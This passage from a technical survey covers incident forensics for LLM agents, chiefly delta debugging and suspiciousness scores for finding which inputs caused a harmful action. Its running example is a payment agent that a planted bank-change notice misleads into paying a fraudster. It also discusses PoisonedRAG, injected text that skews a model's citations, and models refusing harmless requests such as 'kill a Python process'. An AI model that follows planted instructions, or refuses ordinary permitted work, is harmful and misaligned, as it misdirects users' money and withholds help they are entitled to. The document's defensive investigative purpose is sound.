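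In the copy variant, input 7 is a second copy of the notice. The search proceeds as before up to test 7, but test 8 now fails because inputs 3 and 7 are both present, so ddmin discards inputs 5 and 6. It ends with {3, 7}, again after 16 tests. This answer is 1-minimal and correct but incomplete, because the search discarded the other copy of the notice.

### Variants of the search

Many of ddmin's tests in the payment case were on small parts alone, none of which triggered the failure. ddmin also starts a new round of tests after every successful deletion. *Dr. DD* (Kumbhakern, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that these restarts are necessary only once the search is deleting single elements, so they can be postponed until then without losing 1-minimality. Kumbhakern and Gopinath use this version in AutoDiDact. It tries to delete each large chunk of the context in turn, then does the same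 with chunks half the size, and so on down to single inputs. It repeats the single-input pass until no more can be deleted. On the payment agent, this takes 10 distinct tests instead of 16 and gives the same answer.

Probabilistic delta debugging gives each input $i$ an estimated probability $p_i$ that the failure needs it. Before each test, the method sorts the inputs by this probability and chooses how many to delete. Deleting the first $s$ inputs has an expected gain of

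$$E(s) = s \prod_{i=1}^{s} (1 - p_i),$$

the number of inputs deleted times the estimated chance that the failure survives. If every input of the payment agent starts at 0.3, the best first attempt deletes three. If the wrong transfer then stops, at least one of the three was necessary, and the estimate for each rises to $0.3/(1 - 0.7^3) \approx 0.46$. An investigator could give inputs from outside the company a higher starting value than the company's own policy, so that the search tries to delete the policy first.

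Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, compared the method with ddmin on 76 programs and program inputs and found it faster, mainly because it skipped complements and sets already tried. The probabilities mattered little, since a version that replaced them with simple counters performed just as well. In exchange for the speed, the result may not be 1-minimal, because once the method has tried and failed to delete an input alone, it never tries again, even if later deletions have made that input unnecessary. In an investigation, a final pass over the few remaining inputs would fix this with little extra testing.

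Hierarchical delta debugging first tries deleting large units, such as whole tool outputs, then searches inside the ones it has to keep. AutoDiDact also looks for pairs, such as an opening and a closing bracket, that the search can delete together but not separately. A tool call and its result form such a pair in an agent's history. On the 75 of 125 test files where AutoDiDact could find word boundaries, its results were 83% smaller than those of byte-by-byte deletion and took 37% fewer tests. For files under 1 KiB, it needed 1.79 times as many tests, because learning the structure also takes tests. An agent's log already records where each tool output begins and ends, so an investigator needs no tests to find the upper levels of the structure.

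Zeller and Hildebrandt also describe *dd*, a search that shrinks the failing input while enlarging a passing one, until the two differ as little as possible. On the line of code that crashed Mozilla, dd took 7 tests to reach a difference of one character, while ddmin took 26 tests to find the smallest crashing text. On the payment agent, dd might end with two contexts that both contain the email and differ only in the notice. The investigator would quickly learn that adding the notice makes the agent misbehave, but not that the email is also necessary.

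### Asking the model which inputs it used

*Delta Debugging for LLM-Integrated Systems*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services, shortens the search by limiting delta debugging to passages the model has cited. The method wraps each sentence or paragraph of the context in a *semantic marker*, a short code that a program computes from the text. The prompt instructs the model to quote the passages it uses, with their codes, while it reasons. Because the code depends on the text, a program can check whether a quotation is exact.

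The approach depends on accurate citations, so the researchers tested them on 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon. The models answered each of 12 questions about an invented family, such as who someone's cousins are, 10 times. A separate language model judged that 97.5% to 100% of the quotations matched the passages they cited, depending on the model tested.

A model may quote a passage correctly without having used it to answer. To test for this, the researchers deleted parts of the context and asked further questions that required several facts. When they deleted the cited passages, ten of the eleven models answered correctly at most 5% of the time. When they kept only the cited passages, all eleven answered every question correctly. Deleting up to 95% of the uncited text made little difference. Nova Lite improved from 71.7% correct on the full context to 100% on its cited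 passages alone, which suggests that the surplus text had interfered.

The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which still answered 23.3% of questions correctly without the passages it had cited. It had found a longer chain of relatives that led to the same answer, a redundant cause that it had not cited. A search confined to cited passages can't find such a cause, however often it runs. In the copy variant of the payment case, if the model cited only one of the two notices, this search would miss the other.

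To allow for noise, the search runs each test $N$ times and counts a set as failing only if more than $K$ runs fail. This adaptation of ddmin for unpredictable systems is called ND3MIN. To test a set of passages, the program writes the beginning of the model's reply, listing only those passages as references, and the model continues from there. The other passages aren't deleted from the context, so the model can still read them. The test therefore shows whether the model would reach the same answer after citing only the listed passages, not whether it would do so without the others. With the payment agent, an investigator could leave the notice off the prefilled list and the agent might still send the money to the fraudster, because it could still read the account number in the context. The search might then discard the notice as irrelevant.

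The researchers report a laboratory case and an industrial one. In the laboratory case, they planted false facts in a context of 42 passages about the invented family. The model gave a wrong answer and cited 13 passages. The search reduced these to a 1-minimal set of 7, which included the planted false facts, although the question was not directly about them.

The industrial case came from an internal Amazon system that checks whether staff have entered contract terms correctly. The system kept reporting a difference between account numbers that were identical. Its input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, 3 remained: an instruction, a snippet of the contract and the matching data entry. The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to match strictly, but the number had hyphens in one of the two documents. The error stopped when the developers changed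 the instruction. That repair is better evidence of the cause than the search, because it altered the text the model read. Given the three paragraphs and the wrong output, Amazon's coding assistant also proposed a suitable correction, which changed 36 of the input's 29,516 tokens.

In both cases, the minimal set included material that was not at fault. The contract snippet and the data entry were accurate, and the error depended on them only because it required two numbers to compare. A 1-minimal set contains everything the failure depends on, so someone still has to decide which input is at fault.

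These are only two cases, and neither involved an attacker. The faulty passages were false facts and a careless instruction, none of which was written to influence what the model cited. Wang and colleagues found that an injected instruction can influence citations, and if the model leaves the malicious passage off its list, the search begins without it. For an incident that may be an attack, searching the whole context by deletion is slower but safer. The researchers also used ND3MIN only for failures that recurred consistently. When the contract system failed in only some runs, they compared the citations of good and bad runs instead.

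### Refusals, worked examples and agent skills

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging to find which words make a language model refuse a harmless request. One model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. The search reduced the request to the word "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" was used instead.

DDOR removes whole sentences first and starts removing single words only when one sentence is left. It tests only complements. A small model classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human judges on 394 of 400 replies. Across six models, the search took an average of 10.57 calls per prompt on one test set and 17.66 on another. It needs few calls partly because the prompts are short, averaging 8 and 18 words, and partly because it runs each test only once, with the temperature at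 zero.

Rewriting only the words found by the search also tests whether they caused the refusal. This stopped 86% of refusals for the shorter prompts. For the longer ones, it stopped only 52%, while rewriting the whole prompt stopped 64%. Some rewrites may have been poor, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to other triggers left in place, because their method looks for only one set of words per prompt.

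In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) studied *few-shot prompts*, which show a model worked examples of a task before giving it a new one. They deleted as much of the examples as they could while the model still turned programming requests into the same logical formulas. Across six models, each tested at two temperatures, they could delete an average of 65.3% of the characters (range 38.4% to 87.3%). If a shortened prompt gave the right output once but not on a second attempt, the search treated the result as unresolved. This reduces the risk of deleting necessary text but may leave unnecessary text in place. They tested only four programming requests, in two pairs.

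Which parts of a prompt are necessary depends partly on the model. At temperature zero, the prompt minimized on one Qwen model produced usable output on none of the other five models, although 22 of the 30 possible transfers between models worked to some degree. An investigator should therefore run the search on the same version of the model that misbehaved, even if another model is cheaper.

A simplified test can speed up the search if investigators then check the result on the real system. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions a coding agent uses to choose among its *skills*, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. During the search, it simulates the choice, which takes about two seconds per test. It then installs the shortened description in the actual agent. If the agent no longer chooses the skill when it should, *SkillReducer* restores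 the deleted clause that helps most, repeating this up to three times. If that fails, it keeps the original text. An investigator could likewise search by replaying single decisions, then confirm the result in a longer replay with working tools.

### When the search goes wrong

Failures are not always monotone. Suppose the payment agent's context also holds an alert that the new account may be fraudulent and a later message withdrawing the alert. With both present, the agent pays the fraudster. If the investigator removes only the withdrawal, the agent heeds the alert and stops. If the investigator removes only the alert, the agent reads that someone has withdrawn an alert it never saw, and asks the user. If the investigator removes both, the agent pays the fraudster again. ddmin drops the two messages only if they fall in the same part when it tries to remove that part. Otherwise it reports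 all four inputs, two of them unnecessary, and the result is still 1-minimal. After the search, the investigator can try removing the surviving inputs in pairs, which takes six tests for a set of four. It also helps to treat messages that refer to each other as one unit, or to run the search again with the inputs grouped differently.

The search may also end at a different failure from the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to the text formatter NROFF until it crashed, then reduced one crashing input from 1,000 characters to 2. But the two-character input triggered a different fault. When they accepted only crashes at the same place in the program as the original, 60 characters remained. To avoid this problem with an agent, the test oracle can count only the original harmful action as a failure and mark other odd behaviour as unresolved.

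A strict oracle is not always enough, because an agent can take the same action for a different reason. Suppose the supplier's correct account number were in a separate supplier record instead of the payment tool. If the search deleted that record, the notice would be the only source of an account number, and the agent might use it even without the email. The search would then report the notice alone, although in the real incident the record was present and the notice would have had no effect without the email. The investigator can avoid this by keeping the record, and anything else the task needs, in place throughout the search. DDOR has a similar problem. It reduced a request for help with a misleading email for security training to the words "create misleading", which a model might refuse because the harmless purpose is gone. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat their result as enough to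 cause a refusal, but not as the only cause of the original one.

When there are several independent causes, they can be found by removing what the search has found and searching again. Zeller and Hildebrandt did this to learn which of 31 GCC options prevented the crash. The first search found one option in 7 tests. They took it off the list, and a second search found another, again in 7 tests. The compiler still crashed with the remaining 29 options switched on, so there were no more to find.

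Removing the whole set can hide other failing sets that share an input with it. In the copy variant, the first search returns {3, 7}, the email and the second notice. Removing both stops the wrong transfer, so the original notice appears harmless. Removing one member at a time from the full context avoids this problem. Without the email, the agent pays correctly, so every failing set includes the email. Without input 7, the agent still pays the fraudster, and a new search finds {3, 6}. Removing both notices stops the wrong transfer. These steps take 12 more distinct tests, for a total of 28.

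The number of searches needed grows with the number of copies. In a PoisonedRAG attack with five planted texts, the search would probably discard the correct texts and four of the planted ones, so the investigator would need five searches to find all five. When several causes each have substitutes, the number of possible sets multiplies. Zhou and colleagues chose to report one set per prompt because finding every set could take far too many model calls. One set can be enough to start an investigation, provided that the investigator removes its faulty member from the real files and then replays the incident to see whether the agent still misbehaves.

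## Suspiciousness scores from repeated runs

Delta debugging works best on failures that recur reliably, but many agent failures happen only in some runs. In the noisy version of the payment case, the agent reads the same eight inputs every time and sends the money to the fraudster in 60% of runs. *Suspiciousness scores* use this variation by measuring how much more often an input figured in failing runs than in passing ones. Like delta debugging, they come from software testing, where the technique is called *spectrum-based fault localisation*.

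### How the scores work in software

A testing tool runs a faulty program on many test cases. For each test, it records which parts of the program ran (the *spectrum*) and whether the test passed. A formula then gives each part a score, and the programmer inspects the highest-scoring parts first.

Suppose $F$ tests fail and $P$ pass, and that $f$ of the failing tests and $p$ of the passing tests ran a certain part. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list the common formulas, among them these four:

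$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P} \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+p)}}$$

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{f}{F+p} \qquad \text{Kulczynski2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f}{F} + \frac{f}{f+p}\right)$$

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that ran the part with the share of passing tests that ran it. Kulczynski2 averages two ratios: the share of failing tests that ran the part, and the share of tests running the part that failed. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the same two ratios. Jaccard is the number of tests that both failed and ran the part, divided by the number that did at least one of those.

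*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Tarantula with a short program that calculates a fee. The program adds 20% of large amounts where it should add 10%, and two of its five tests fail. The table also gives the other three scores.

| Part of the program | Failing tests that ran it (of 2) | Passing tests that ran it (of 3) | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
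| Adds 20% (the bug) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checks whether the amount exceeds 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Three parts that every test runs | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Adds a priority surcharge | 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Adds 10% to smaller amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a flat charge | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four formulas rank the bug first here, but they differ when there is little evidence. If a part ran in one of ten failing tests and in no passing test, Tarantula gives it the top score of 1, the same as a part that ran in all ten. Ochiai gives it 0.32. No formula is best for every program, so *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) combines four of them. Kanwal and colleagues scored regions of a robot's workspace instead of lines of code. They compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated runs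 and found that the formulas' relative performance changed with the size of the regions.

### Deciding whether a run used an input

*SemLoc* (2026) points out that these scores assume a failing run executes the program differently from the passing runs. That assumption is often false for agents. The payment agent reads all eight inputs in every run, so the fraudulent notice and the page of exchange rates appear in exactly the same passing and failing runs. Tarantula gives both 0.5. Ochiai gives both the square root of the failure rate, which is 0.95 if nine runs in ten fail, so even the exchange rates look highly suspicious.

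A testing tool can record which lines of a program ran, but no comparable tool shows which sentences an agent acted on. In *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with coding agents' skills. The agent loads the whole skill document and interprets it in its own way, so a log can't show which instructions the agent used in a run.

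To get a useful score, an investigator needs to define "used" so that an input is used in some runs but not in others. An input can count as used when the model cites it, the agent retrieves it, or the investigator includes it at random.

Citations are easy to collect because they leave the context unchanged, but they record only what the model reports using. Suppose that in ten runs of the noisy version, the model cites the email every time. In four runs it distrusts the change of bank and pays the account on file. In the other six it makes the wrong transfer, and those are the only runs in which it cites the notice. The notice then gets the top score. The email scores the same as an input that makes no difference, because it is cited in every run, although no wrong transfer happens without it. If the model also quotes the payment policy whenever it justifies a wrong transfer, the policy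 ties with the notice even though it didn't cause the transfers.

Retrieval varies because an agent words its searches differently from run to run. Retrieval records are better than citations because they show what the model actually received, and an investigator may already have them in old logs. But inputs that are always retrieved together get the same score. Suppose the payment agent searches for "change of bank" in half its runs, and the search returns the email, the notice and the minutes of a meeting where the supplier mentioned the change. In the other runs it finds none of them. If the first half all fail and the rest pass, the three inputs get the same score even though the minutes do not contribute to the failure, and more runs of the same kind would not separate them.

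Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, describe suspiciousness scores as "fundamentally associational". They say the scores work poorly when several faults could each cause the failure, when one fault causes it before another can, and when later code hides an error. Their tool alters parts of the code and checks whether the failing test behaves differently. On a standard set of Java bugs, it ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than the best competing tool that made the same alterations but scored them statistically.

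### The Amazon score

*Delta Debugging for LLM-Integrated Systems* proposes a suspiciousness score for failures too irregular for a deletion search. It counts a passage as used when the model cites the passage's marker. The score for a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{|R_f^s|}{|R_f|} - \frac{|R_p^s|}{|R_p|},$$

the share of failing runs that cite the passage minus the share of passing runs that do. It ranges from −1 to 1. A passage with a high score may have misled the model. A strongly negative score points to a passage that the model cited when it answered well and overlooked when it failed.

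The researchers used the score on Amazon's contract-checking system, described earlier. The system read commitment terms, which are lists of dates and sums of money, correctly in some contracts and wrongly in others that looked much the same. They ran one problematic input ten times and got three different answers, the most common of which appeared in six runs. They had no answer key, so they treated that answer as correct and the other four runs as failures.

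The highest score was 0.70, although the formula can't produce exactly that value from ten runs (the nearest are 0.67 and 0.71). The two passages that stood out were an instruction to find the commitments in the main contract or its amendments, and a section of the main contract that listed some. The instruction didn't specify which document to follow when both listed commitments. Amazon's coding assistant, given the five highest-scoring passages, proposed a 37-token addition that gave amendments precedence. The model then gave the same correct answer in all ten new runs.

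The successful repair is stronger evidence than the score because it is less likely to be due to luck. With four failing and six passing runs, a passage that the model cites at random half the time has a 2.5% chance of scoring 0.67 or more. Among 20 such passages, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If the repair had not changed the 60% chance of a right answer in each run, ten right answers in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

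The majority vote is the weakest part of the procedure, because it assumes that the model is usually right. This assumption fails in the paper's own illustration, where the question is whether a user must create a cloud function from the same account that holds its container image. The paper earlier identifies "yes" as a wrong answer caused by an outdated sentence in the documentation. Seven of the ten runs answer "yes", so the vote marks them as correct and the three right answers as failures. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every score, so the passages that the model cited only when it answered correctly come out as the most suspicious.

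An attack makes this error more likely, because the attacker wants the wrong action to be the usual one. In the noisy payment case, wrong transfers form a majority in 63% of ten-run samples and tie in another 20%. Someone investigating a known incident does not need to vote, since the test oracle can check for the fraudster's account number. Voting is more reasonable for a system with a good record that occasionally gives an odd answer.

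### Including inputs at random

An investigator who can replay the agent's decision can also create the variation deliberately. For each run of the payment agent, a coin toss decides whether each of the eight inputs goes into the context. A quarter of the runs contain both the email and the notice, and only these runs fail. The email is in all of the failing runs and a third of the passing ones, so its score under Amazon's formula is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The notice gets the same score. Each of the other six inputs is in half of the failing runs and half of the passing ones, so it scores 0.

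The table gives the scores that each formula approaches over many runs, for the original case and for the variant with a copied notice.

| Case and input | Amazon | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: email, notice | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Original: each other input | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Copy: email | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
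| Copy: each notice | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Copy: each other input | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The formulas agree on the order, but Amazon's is easier to read because an innocent input scores zero.

Random inclusion is what turns the correlation into evidence of cause. In ordinary runs, the wording of a search may both bring in an input and influence the payment. A coin toss has no such connection with the outcome. Let $q$ be the probability of including each input and $r$ the share of runs that fail. Then

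$$\text{score} = \text{effect} \times \frac{q(1-q)}{r(1-r)},$$

where the effect is the failure rate with the input minus the failure rate without it. For the email, the effect is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.1875 gives 2/3. The multiplier is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by score also ranks them by their average causal effect. The meeting minutes, which tied with the email and the notice when one search returned all three, now score 0.

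If the investigator reruns the whole task, the score has to count the inputs that the coin made available, whether or not the agent opened them. Suppose the agent opens the notice only after reading the email. If the score counted only opened files, the notice would appear in every failing run and no passing run. The notice would then score 1 and the email 2/3, although the fraud depends equally on both.

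The number of runs needed depends mainly on how many of them fail. An innocent input has a one in two chance of being in a given failing run, so after eight failures, the chance that it was in all of them is 1 in 256. Eight failures take about 32 runs, twice the 16 tests that ddmin needed on the same case. The difference shrinks as the context grows. With 256 inputs, 13 failures in about 52 runs leave a 3% chance that at least one innocent input was in every failing run, and ddmin takes 44 to 58 tests. The investigator can also start all the random runs at once, because none depends on another's result.

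Noise does less harm here than in a deletion search, because a run where the agent pays correctly by chance lowers a score slightly but can't send the search in the wrong direction. In the noisy version of the payment case, it takes about 53 runs to get eight failures, whereas delta debugging takes 67 to 80 model calls.

Redundant causes are harder to find. If the files held five copies of the notice, each copy would score only 0.03, and distinguishing that score from zero would take about 4,000 runs. A second round of runs can raise the copies' scores. If the investigator keeps the email in every run and includes each other input only 20% of the time, a third of the runs pass, none of them containing a copy, and each copy scores 0.30. Navaratnarajah and colleagues use a different measure, the *degree of responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes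 the input and alters the outcome. The email then scores 1 and each of the five copies scores 1/5, but finding the smallest set can require far more tests.

A score also doesn't show how inputs combine. Under Amazon's formula, the email and the notice each score 2/3 whether the agent needs both to make the wrong transfer or either alone is enough. The counts behind the score distinguish these cases. The email is in every failing run if the agent needs both, and in no passing run if either is enough.

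Including each input half the time suits a failure that depends on one or two inputs. If the failure depends on four, only one run in 16 fails, but raising the inclusion rate to 80% makes 41% of runs fail. Pouget and colleagues also had to choose a rate when they ranked the decisions of agents trained to play simple games. In each run, their method replaced some of the agent's decisions at random with a default action, such as repeating the previous move. Most runs failed when it replaced too many decisions, and the researchers learned little when it replaced too few. To test the ranking, they kept only the highest-ranked decisions and used the default everywhere else. The agents often played about as well even when the default action was used in 90% of situations.

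### FAMAS: scoring the agents' actions

FAMAS, a method Ge and colleagues presented in 2025, uses suspiciousness scores to rank the actions of agents in a team rather than the inputs they read. It reruns the failed task 20 times, and a language model condenses each log into steps that record which agent acted, what it did and what state resulted. The model also groups steps that describe the same thing in different words.

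FAMAS then scores each step of the original failed run with a modified Kulczynski2 formula. An action that occurs $m$ times in a run counts as $0.9^{m-1}$ instead of 1, which reduces the weight of routine actions that recur everywhere. The score rises if the action was repeated within that failed run or makes up a large part of what its agent usually does.

In one of the paper's examples, a team of agents had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. One agent searched with a poor query at steps 3 and 21. It made the same kind of search in failed reruns but searched differently in successful ones. A language model that read only the log identified a harmless step as the cause because that step contained the words "file not found".

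Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts had agreed on the agent and action responsible for the failure in each log.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, with the task's correct answer | 35.0% | 19.7% |
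| Reruns scored with plain Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Reruns scored with plain Ochiai | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% |

Tarantula did so badly mainly because some tasks had no successful rerun. Without successes to compare with the failures, it gives every action the same score, and a tie for first place counts as a miss. The other formulas still rank the actions in such cases, but only by how often each one recurs in failed runs. Part of FAMAS's accuracy may therefore come from finding actions the agent takes often, rather than from comparing failed runs with successful ones.

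The results also differ between the two parts of the benchmark. On 126 logs from automatically generated systems, which ran for at most ten steps, FAMAS found the right action 23.8% of the time, against 19.1% for random choice. On 58 longer logs from a hand-built system, it found the right action 41.4% of the time, against 4.2% for random choice. With only 58 logs, the 95% confidence interval for the 41.4% is about 29% to 54%. Ge and colleagues also tried out the method's settings on the same 184 logs. Changing the discount for repeated actions varied the number of correctly identified actions between 46 and 54, so some of the advantage may not carry over to new cases.

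FAMAS takes an average of 105 minutes per case, with averages of 38 minutes for the generated systems and 248 for the hand-built one. Calculating the scores takes less than a minute, and rerunning the tasks and condensing the logs take up the rest. With five reruns, FAMAS still found an average of 46 correct actions, compared with 54 with 20 reruns.

As with other forms of failure attribution, the action FAMAS ranks highest may not reveal which document was responsible. FAMAS does not randomise anything, so that action may even be a symptom, such as repeated searches by an agent that has already gone wrong.

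SkillMorph, the system in the group's 2026 paper, scores actions with a version of the Ochiai formula. A language model then searches the skill files that the agent consulted for the guidance behind each suspicious action. In one example, agents handled databases badly in two tasks after reading the same reference file, which lacked the necessary rules. After SkillMorph revised a set of software engineering skills, agents succeeded in 92.2% of attempts at new tasks, up from 75.4%. The best competing method reached 89.4%, so the suspiciousness scores may have added little. The improvement also doesn't prove that the model traced each action to the right passage, because useful new guidance can help wherever it is added.

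### Later results on Who&When

Methods that read a single log have since scored higher than FAMAS on the full benchmark. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, a filter that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It selects the 20% of steps that deviate most and passes them, with their neighbouring steps, to a language model that makes the final judgement. Combined with CORRECT, an existing attribution method, DuoTrace identified 72.3% of agents and 50.0% of steps, compared with 62.5% and 41.9% for CORRECT alone.

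FAMAS still leads at finding the faulty step in logs from the hand-built system, with 41.4% against 31.0% for DuoTrace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 29.3% on the same logs, although its method found 55.2% of faulty steps in the generated logs. Reruns provide evidence that a single log lacks, and this extra evidence may matter more in long runs.

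DuoTrace's scores measure how unusual a step is, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an unusual step is not necessarily the cause of the failure. A harmful step that looks normal, such as the wrong transfer in the payment case, may never reach the judge.

Research is also moving to larger benchmarks. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 multi-agent runs from Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When. It leaves out the single-agent runs because methods already attribute nearly all of those failures correctly.

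High accuracy on such tests depends on whether each failure has one decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures of customer service agents by replay and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up before finishing the task. The convention in those cases is to label the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run. Across their tests, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

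## Scoring inputs by removing them: leave-one-out, Shapley values and regression

Delta debugging and suspiciousness scores use only whether each replay failed or passed. The model's probabilities carry more information. Suppose removing an input lowers the chance of a wrong transfer from 60% to 40%. An investigator who only counts failures would need about 95 replays with the input and 95 without it to detect the difference reliably. If the investigator can read the model's probabilities, one calculation with the input and one without it are enough. *Removal scores* use these probabilities to measure how much each input contributed to an action.

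### The probability of a fixed action

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The investigator can therefore change the context and run the model on the recorded action instead of generating a new one. Multiplying the probabilities of the action's tokens gives the probability that the model would have written exactly this action given the changed context.

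Let $N$ be the full set of inputs, and let $v(S)$ be this chance when the context contains only the inputs in $S$, the instructions and the user's request. Calculating $v(S)$ takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the model. In the noisy version of the payment case, one pass gives $v(N) = 0.6$ if the agent always words the wrong transfer the same way. Estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points by replaying the case would take about 92 replays.

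Long actions have very small probabilities. If an action has 100 tokens and the model gives each a 95% chance, the whole action has a chance of only 0.6%. Many methods therefore compare the logarithms of probabilities to measure relative change, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.06 counts the same as a fall from 0.006 to 0.0006.

An investigator can also score just part of what the model wrote. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a chosen statement by the probability of its tokens, given the context and everything the model wrote before it. For the payment agent, that part is the account number, because the wording of the payment reference doesn't matter. As with replay, the investigator should start where the agent first wrote the number, because the model can copy any later mention from its own text.

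All this requires a model that returns probabilities for text the investigator supplies. Anyone running an open model can get them, but a hosted service may return only text. In that case, Wang and colleagues generate a new output and compare it with the original using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. BLEU would work badly for the payment agent, because a correct payment and a fraudulent one differ only in the account number. Replaying each context several times and using the share of wrong transfers as $v(S)$ would work better, although it again requires the extra computation of repeated runs. The other option is a *proxy model*, an open model that reads the same context and action and supplies the probabilities.

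### One input alone, or all but one

*Single-input scoring* puts each input in the context by itself. *Leave-one-out* removes one input from the full context and measures how far the probability falls:

$$\text{single}(i) = v(\{i\}) \qquad\qquad \text{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

With eight inputs, single-input scoring takes eight passes and leave-one-out takes nine, because it also needs the full context. Wang and colleagues use plain probabilities, as in this section. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the difference between log probabilities.

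In the original payment case, single-input scoring flags nothing, because neither the email nor the notice is enough alone. Leave-one-out gives both a score of 1 and every other input 0. In the noisy version, the email and the notice each score 0.6.

Both methods fail on the copy variant. Leave-one-out gives the email a score of 1 and each notice a score of 0, because removing one notice leaves the other in place. An investigator would learn that the email mattered but not where the account number came from. Single-input scoring again gives every input 0.

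In a PoisonedRAG attack with five planted texts, each text can usually produce the false answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues tested this attack on three sets of questions, single-input scoring found 76% to 87% of the planted texts, while leave-one-out found 24% to 34%. Using both methods helps show how inputs combine. Two inputs that cause the misbehavior only when together each score 0 alone and 1 under leave-one-out, and these scores are reversed if either input is enough.

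### Cheaper leave-one-out

Leave-one-out takes one pass per input, which becomes expensive when a large model reads a long context divided into sentences. AttriBoT combines four ways to reduce the cost:

- **Caching.** As a model reads, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. These depend only on the text up to that point, so removing input 6 leaves the results for inputs 1 to 5 unchanged and the program can reuse them. In theory this halves the computation. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.
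- **Scoring in two stages.** The program first removes whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then removes single sentences from this shortened context. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the score of a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **A smaller proxy model.** A small model from the same family reads the large model's answer and supplies the probabilities. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model it stood in for. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88.
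- **Pruning with the proxy.** The small model discards the inputs with low scores, and the large model scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept its top ten sentences, these included 85% of the ones that stood out under the large model.

Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. If the payment agent's eight documents contain 150 sentences, scoring every sentence takes 151 passes. Scoring whole documents first takes 9 passes, and then scoring the 16 sentences in the email and the notice takes another 17, for a total of 26.

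The two-stage method can still discard a redundant cause. If the two copies of the notice fall in different groups, both groups score 0 and the program may drop them. If both copies fall in the same group, removing that group stops the wrong transfer, so the group gets a high score.

Another risk is that a proxy's scores show which inputs influence the proxy, and these may differ from the inputs that influenced the agent's own model. Liu and colleagues tested proxies from the same family as the large model, on questions with answers in the text. A small model may be more likely than the agent's model to accept a change of bank details, or may miss the connection between the email and the notice. If the proxy gives the recorded transfer a very low probability even with the full context, its scores are little evidence of what caused the incident.

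*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes in another way. It gives each input a number from 0, where the model reads the input normally, to 1, where the model's attention ignores it. Leave-one-out sets one input's number to 1 and repeats this for each input. The new method changes many of the numbers together, in random combinations, and measures how fast the probability starts to change and how that rate itself changes. It uses the same set of measurements to estimate the effect of removing each input on its own.

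The number of model calls needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of inputs. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The method needs access to gradients, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text. It also assumes *stability*, meaning that the more complex effects of turning several dials shrink quickly, however long the context is. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, the effects shrank this way. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that with so few passages, removing each one directly might be faster.

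All these shortcuts approximate leave-one-out, so even a perfect approximation would give both notices in the copy variant a score of 0.

### Shapley values

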